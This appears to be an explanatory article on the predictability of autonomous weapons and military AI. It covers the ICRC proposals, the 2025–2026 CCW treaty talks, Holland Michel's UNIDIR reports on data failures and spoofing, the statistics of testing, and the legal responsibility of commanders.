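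Since then, testing has advanced further than work on defining the terms, which remain unsettled. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, treats predictability, understandability and reliability as dimensions of transparency, and notes that people understand transparency in various ways. In a September 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense (2025) recommends continuous testing, certification for particular tasks, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail.

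The hardest part of a rule banning insufficiently predictable weapons is finding metrics to decide what is sufficient. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand wrote that predictability and understandability are "not static or universally measurable qualities," and called developing metrics an open technical challenge. At a public event that September, UNIDIR (2021) was still asking what "sufficient" meant.

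Even reliability, which is easier to measure, takes a lot of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If 10 features of a battlefield, such as light, weather and terrain, can each take five values, there are almost 10 million combinations. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also concludes that nobody can test modern machine learning in every condition, and that there is typically no formal theory that guarantees how a model will behave.

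No single score could describe a weapon, because the score would change with the crew and the place. Grading a particular weapon with a trained crew, for one task in one kind of terrain, is more realistic. Certification by task does roughly this, but a treaty cannot list every combination of weapon, crew, task and terrain.

A legal rule is still possible. Commanders already have to avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no formula defines that either. But a state that judges its own weapon by a vague standard has a strong incentive to find the weapon predictable enough.

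### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed such a rule in May 2021, recommending that states expressly ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would build on existing law. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* notes that an attack is already indiscriminate if it uses a method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open, so the proposal has the difficulty that Holland Michel described eight months earlier.

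The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the rest, including on their types of target, operating time and area. Inspectors and commanders can check these limits without measuring predictability, which avoids much of the difficulty. The limits also act directly on what makes a weapon unpredictable. A loitering munition that flies at 100 kilometers an hour can reach any point within about 17 kilometers in 10 minutes, an area of roughly 870 square kilometers. In an hour it can reach about 31,400 square kilometers, so the area in which something unforeseen might happen is 36 times as large.

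Holland Michel, Spazian and Anand likewise judged that a system that carries out every step of a mission autonomously was probably not feasible, militarily desirable or lawful, but that limited autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be feasible and legal. Their doubt about feasibility now looks dated, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own.

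Limiting where and how long a weapon can operate reduces the number of mistakes it can make but doesn't correct its software, so a munition that misidentifies tractors as tanks will still do so within a small area.

### The treaty talks in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked the Group of Governmental Experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

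The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* does not use the words "predictability" or "explainability", but much of its substance matches Holland Michel's analysis. It would prohibit the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This is close to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but the test applies to each use of a weapon.

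The draft also has measures for most of the factors that affect predictability. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human involvement, including through learning in real time. They should also test weapons in realistic simulations, provide understandable interfaces and train personnel in what the weapons can and cannot do. The clearest gap is that the draft mentions no limit on how many autonomous weapons may operate together in a swarm.

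Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a consultation in January 2026 at which participants complained that the draft had lost previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. During the March session, the number of states in favor of negotiations rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations, though it wanted to add a ban on weapons that target people.

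The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it to other diplomats the following week. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he said that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, so the report kept the idea of understandability. Another United Nations transcript shows that the demand for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment," a change that Greece accepted although it preferred the earlier wording. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

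The new definition creates a further problem for predictability. It covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the parts to form an integrated whole. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that in a military network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. It may therefore be impossible to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon. Reviewers would then struggle to test it, because the combination might first exist during an attack.

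States also disagreed about what to do with the text. Austria wanted it to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But decisions required consensus, and the conference ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). For now, each government decides through its own legal review whether a weapon is predictable enough. These reviews are often secret, and Spazian and colleagues noted that states do not conduct them uniformly.

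## The 2021 report on data failures in autonomous weapons

*Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel's second UNIDIR report, published on May 17, 2021, explains that autonomous weapons are hard to predict partly because they act on data they collect as they operate. Holland Michel wrote that these data must be complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data that developers used to build and test the system. War makes this difficult, because smoke blocks cameras, people take cover and enemies try to deceive sensors. Autonomous systems will therefore sometimes fail, and he called these failures "known unknowns" because nobody can say in advance how or when they will happen.

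### Four kinds of data issue

Spazian and colleagues, citing the report, list the most common data issues as incomplete, low-quality, and false data, and differences between the data from development and the data in use.

Data are incomplete when they leave out something that matters. Some people have suggested allowing autonomous weapons to attack only other machines, such as uncrewed drones. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel replied that such a weapon could still attack people if its data about a building were incomplete. For example, its camera might pick up a drone in a hangar doorway but not the mechanics behind the wall. The software would correctly label the drone, find no people and attack, killing the mechanics. Better image recognition would not prevent this, because the mechanics are not in the image.

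Data can cover the right things and still be of low quality. Holland Michel told The Economist in a 2021 article that even a speck of dust on a sensor could, in a particular light, lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as military. A weapon with permission to attack military vehicles might then fire at a bus. A person looking at the same picture might notice the dust, but the software has only the pixel values unless someone has added a check for a dirty lens. Law in Action reposted the article as *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*.

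False data can be sharp and complete. They often come from deliberate deception by an adversary, known as spoofing. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8. A Tesla's camera read the sign as 85, and the car began to speed up. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on an apple, and their image-recognition model identified the apple as an iPod. Popular Science described a hypothetical military version, in which a robot clearing a street of explosives passes over a bomb labeled "soccer ball".

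Neither experiment involved a weapon, and the Tesla was an older model whose camera system the company had already stopped using. But the experiments show how cheap spoofing can be, and soldiers have a much stronger motive to do it than anyone on an ordinary road.

Finally, data can be complete, sharp and true but differ from the data used in development. The Economist noted that a weapon trained on Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that where civilians commonly carry guns, a system whose training data leave this out may label them as threats. An autonomous weapon could then attack a farmer carrying a rifle because its software labeled the farmer a fighter, even though the camera's picture was accurate.

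Popular Science also describes a real targeting error. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated on video an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets. The demonstration shows that a company can present a system as able to tell targets apart while an obvious error is on the screen, but not which data issue was to blame or how often the software made such mistakes.

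### From a drone's error to an attack

A data issue can make even an unarmed system harmful. Holland Michel asked readers of Popular Science to imagine a reconnaissance drone that, because of spoofing or bad data, wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on this rating might not know it was faulty or have time to check.

Suppose families are sheltering in basements, where the drone's infrared camera cannot detect their body heat. The software finds few warm bodies and puts the chance that civilians are present at 2 percent. A planner's map shows the area in green. An artillery officer who sees only the map chooses large shells, and the commander approves the attack because the expected civilian harm looks close to zero. Each of them acts reasonably on the information they have, but nobody has told them the main reason to doubt it, which is that the camera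 cannot see below ground.

Extra checks help only if they use different data. If two independent checks each miss civilians 5 percent of the time, both will miss them in 0.25 percent of cases. If the second check relies on the same images as the first, both can still miss them 5 percent of the time.

### Why testing cannot list every failure

Soldiers can watch for a fault that testers have found, such as a camera that mistakes trees for people. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people. If this error never appeared in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

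Testers cannot find all such faults. An autonomous system's output depends on conditions on the battlefield, the contents of its memory, its mission and the actions open to it. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US government, consider the combinations of these factors so numerous and varied that nobody could test even a representative sample.

Statistics can still put a limit on the failure rate without listing the failures. The requirement of about 3,000 faultless trials comes from a short formula. If a weapon fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is:

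(1 − p)ⁿ

A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a weapon with a higher rate has a smaller chance. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they see one failure, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 630.

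Suppose the trials covered only 95 percent of the situations the weapon meets in a war. It fails once in 1,000 uses in those situations, but once in five in the other 5 percent, perhaps in snow. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 11 in 1,000, which is 11 times the rate in the trials. Another 30,000 trials without snow would not reveal the problem.

### Are autonomous weapons different?

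Engineers have never been able to foresee every failure of a complex weapon. In UNIDIR's press release for the report (2021), Holland Michel acknowledged that all such weapons fail but said autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

The history of ordinary software is evidence against the word "unique". In February 1991, an American Patriot air-defense battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 US soldiers. The battery's software, which used no machine learning, stored the value of a tenth of a second with a very small error. After 100 hours of continuous operation, its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the battery looked for the missile in the wrong place, a failure the soldiers there had not foreseen.

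Engineers traced the Patriot's error to one calculation and corrected it. A neural network that mistakes radiators for people, however, usually has no single faulty line of code to correct. Developers can retrain it on pictures of radiators, but this may change how it classifies other pictures, so they have to test it again.

This difference comes from machine learning rather than autonomy. A landmine attacks without further human action, but its main failure, exploding under a civilian, is easy to foresee. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) similarly separates modern AI-powered weapons from older autonomous ones and calls for distinct rules. Holland Michel's claim is most convincing for weapons that use machine-learning software in varied surroundings. It also applies to machine-learning software that only advises people,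 which he addressed three years later.

### The responsibility paradox

Under international humanitarian law, a commander's responsibility depends largely on what they could reasonably have known. Suppose a legal review finds no sign that a weapon confuses radiators with people, and the weapon then fires into an apartment building because it mistakes a radiator for a person. The commander had no specific reason to expect this fault, so was not required to guard against it. Yet everyone involved knew that the weapon would fail somehow. Spazian and colleagues explain that this general knowledge might itself be a reason to anticipate harm, and they call the conflict the "known unknowns" paradox.

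States could keep the narrow view, which holds people responsible only for faults they had specific reason to expect. This protects soldiers from blame for accidents, but it also gives armed forces a reason not to search thoroughly for faults, since they have a duty to deal with each one they find.

Alternatively, states could require commanders to allow for the certainty that some failures will happen, for example by keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians. It is then hard to say how much caution is enough. If a known fault kills 10 civilians in one attack out of 100, the expected harm is 0.1 deaths per attack, and a commander can weigh this against the military advantage. For an unknown fault, the commander knows neither the probability of failure nor the number of deaths it would cause.

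Responsibility could also fall on someone other than the commander. Persi Paoli and colleagues report growing interest in holding companies liable, perhaps through contract law or duties of due diligence, because international law mainly addresses states and individuals. A state can be responsible for its forces' violations even when no individual is guilty of a crime. But if the attack was an honest accident, the state may not have committed a violation.

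The most practical answer is to limit the damage any failure can do. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks. It also proposes using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present and, where possible, enabling a person to switch them off. Where that is not possible, the weapon should destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose. Nobody has to identify the fault in advance to apply these rules, but they reduce the military value of autonomy, particularly in cities.

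### Remedies and their limits

*Known Unknowns* also considers technical and policy remedies. Drawing on the report, Spazian and colleagues write that legal reviewers should check how closely a weapon's training and test environments match the places where it will operate, and whether its operators could anticipate or respond to problems. Current testing methods are poorly suited to either task and need a major overhaul.

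The ICRC points out that training data can quickly lose their value once a war begins, because each side changes its tactics to surprise the other. Developers can collect more unusual examples, and one specialist quoted by Breaking Defense (2020) asked whether they should deliberately favor "the weird stuff". Such examples help with odd events that have already happened, but less with tricks that an enemy has yet to invent. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe protection against spoofing as an area of active research "that has not yet been fully solved".

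Backup systems have drawbacks too. A second sensor may catch the first one's mistakes, but it adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Operators who know there is a backup may also check the output less carefully.

A more direct remedy is software that detects when its data are unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier's confidence score does not reliably show this. Suppose a program can label an object only as a tank, a truck or a bus, and a tree produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. A standard formula raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For "tank", this gives 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94 percent. The score is high because the percentages must add up to 100 and "none of these" is not an option.

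Developers can add a separate detector that measures how much an input differs from the training data and alerts a person when the difference is too large. As with the software that looks for suspicious driving, most of the detector's alarms can be false when real cases are rare. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar images. The detector may also miss a successful spoof, since spoofs are designed to look familiar.

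Such methods had not solved the problem by 2026. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a targeting algorithm moved to a new environment will produce confident but wrong outputs. It concludes that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to spot these errors in real time. ARI campaigns for AI safeguards, but Cummings (2026), an engineer who opposes outright bans on AI weapons, has similar concerns. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, she expects AI weapons to share the problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and hidden failure modes. She calls for rigorous testing and governance rather than bans.

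### From weapons to advice

Holland Michel extended the argument to decision support systems in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a May 2024 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross. The report defines these systems as computerized tools that display, combine or analyze information for a human decision-maker, or propose ways to reach a goal. They don't make the decision, but they often influence it heavily. The imaginary reconnaissance drone in the 2021 report was already part of such a system, since people acted on its estimate.

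In *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, a Just Security article published with the report, he described three things that users need to know about any system's output. Uncertainties are gaps in the information available to the system. An infrared satellite, for instance, does not record color. Assumptions are used to turn data into labels. A rule that labels any object approaching at more than 300 knots a threat, for example, would also cover many airliners. Biases are systematic differences between the conditions a system was built for and those in which people use it. He didn't think anyone could remove bias completely, so he thought users should limit a system to situations where its biases matter less.

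One of his examples shows how an assumption can become less reliable during a war. According to reports he cites, systems in Gaza have treated frequent changes of phone number as one of several signs that someone is a fighter. But civilians there also change numbers, because they lose their phones or their service. In an imaginary city with 10,000 fighters and 990,000 civilians, if 60 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of the civilians change numbers, fighters make up about 11 percent of the people who do so. If the war raises the civilian rate to 30 percent, fighters make up only about 2 percent. The phone data are accurate in both cases, but in the second a change of number is a much weaker sign that someone is a fighter.

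Holland Michel also claimed in the article that "AI systems do not fail." He argued that computers do what they are programmed to do unless they are hacked or malfunction, and that the humans who act on a wrong output are at fault. His purpose was to keep the legal duty with people. The claim is less convincing as a description of machine learning, because developers don't choose the patterns a network learns and don't intend it to label a child with a stick as a gunman. His 2021 report treated such errors as system failures, which is more useful to anyone trying to prevent them.

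The new wording does not remove the paradox either. Holland Michel accepted that an operator could not be fully to blame for hidden assumptions or biases, and thought designers and leaders would probably escape blame as well. Human review helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and notes that stress makes it worse. When several decision support systems feed into one plan, an error in one can spread through the rest.

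The same tools can protect civilians. The ICRC notes that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, and that software could track civilians' movements or recognize protected emblems. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) recognize why commanders want help combining large amounts of information quickly, but argue that commanders also need to understand the limits of these systems.

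By 2026, giving advice had become a main use of military AI. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon (2026) observed that militaries were using AI mainly for planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks. She was particularly concerned about cities, where civilian infrastructure is closely connected. Software that records a power station's link to a barracks but not to a hospital's water pumps would have incomplete data in Holland Michel's sense. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast in August 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools help his forces sift through vast amounts of data in seconds.

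Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told PBS that militaries used to rely on models trained on specific data for specific tasks, but now use large language models for decision support. Broader training makes it less likely that an object will be entirely new to a model, but it also makes it harder for reviewers to follow the recommendation in *Known Unknowns* to compare the training data with a particular battlefield.

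Governments have begun to pay more attention to these uses. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general, not just in weapons. The ICRC has since recommended that states conduct legal reviews of decision support systems that affect the use of weapons. The text that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026 covers only systems that can attack without a human operator intervening, so it leaves out decision support systems.
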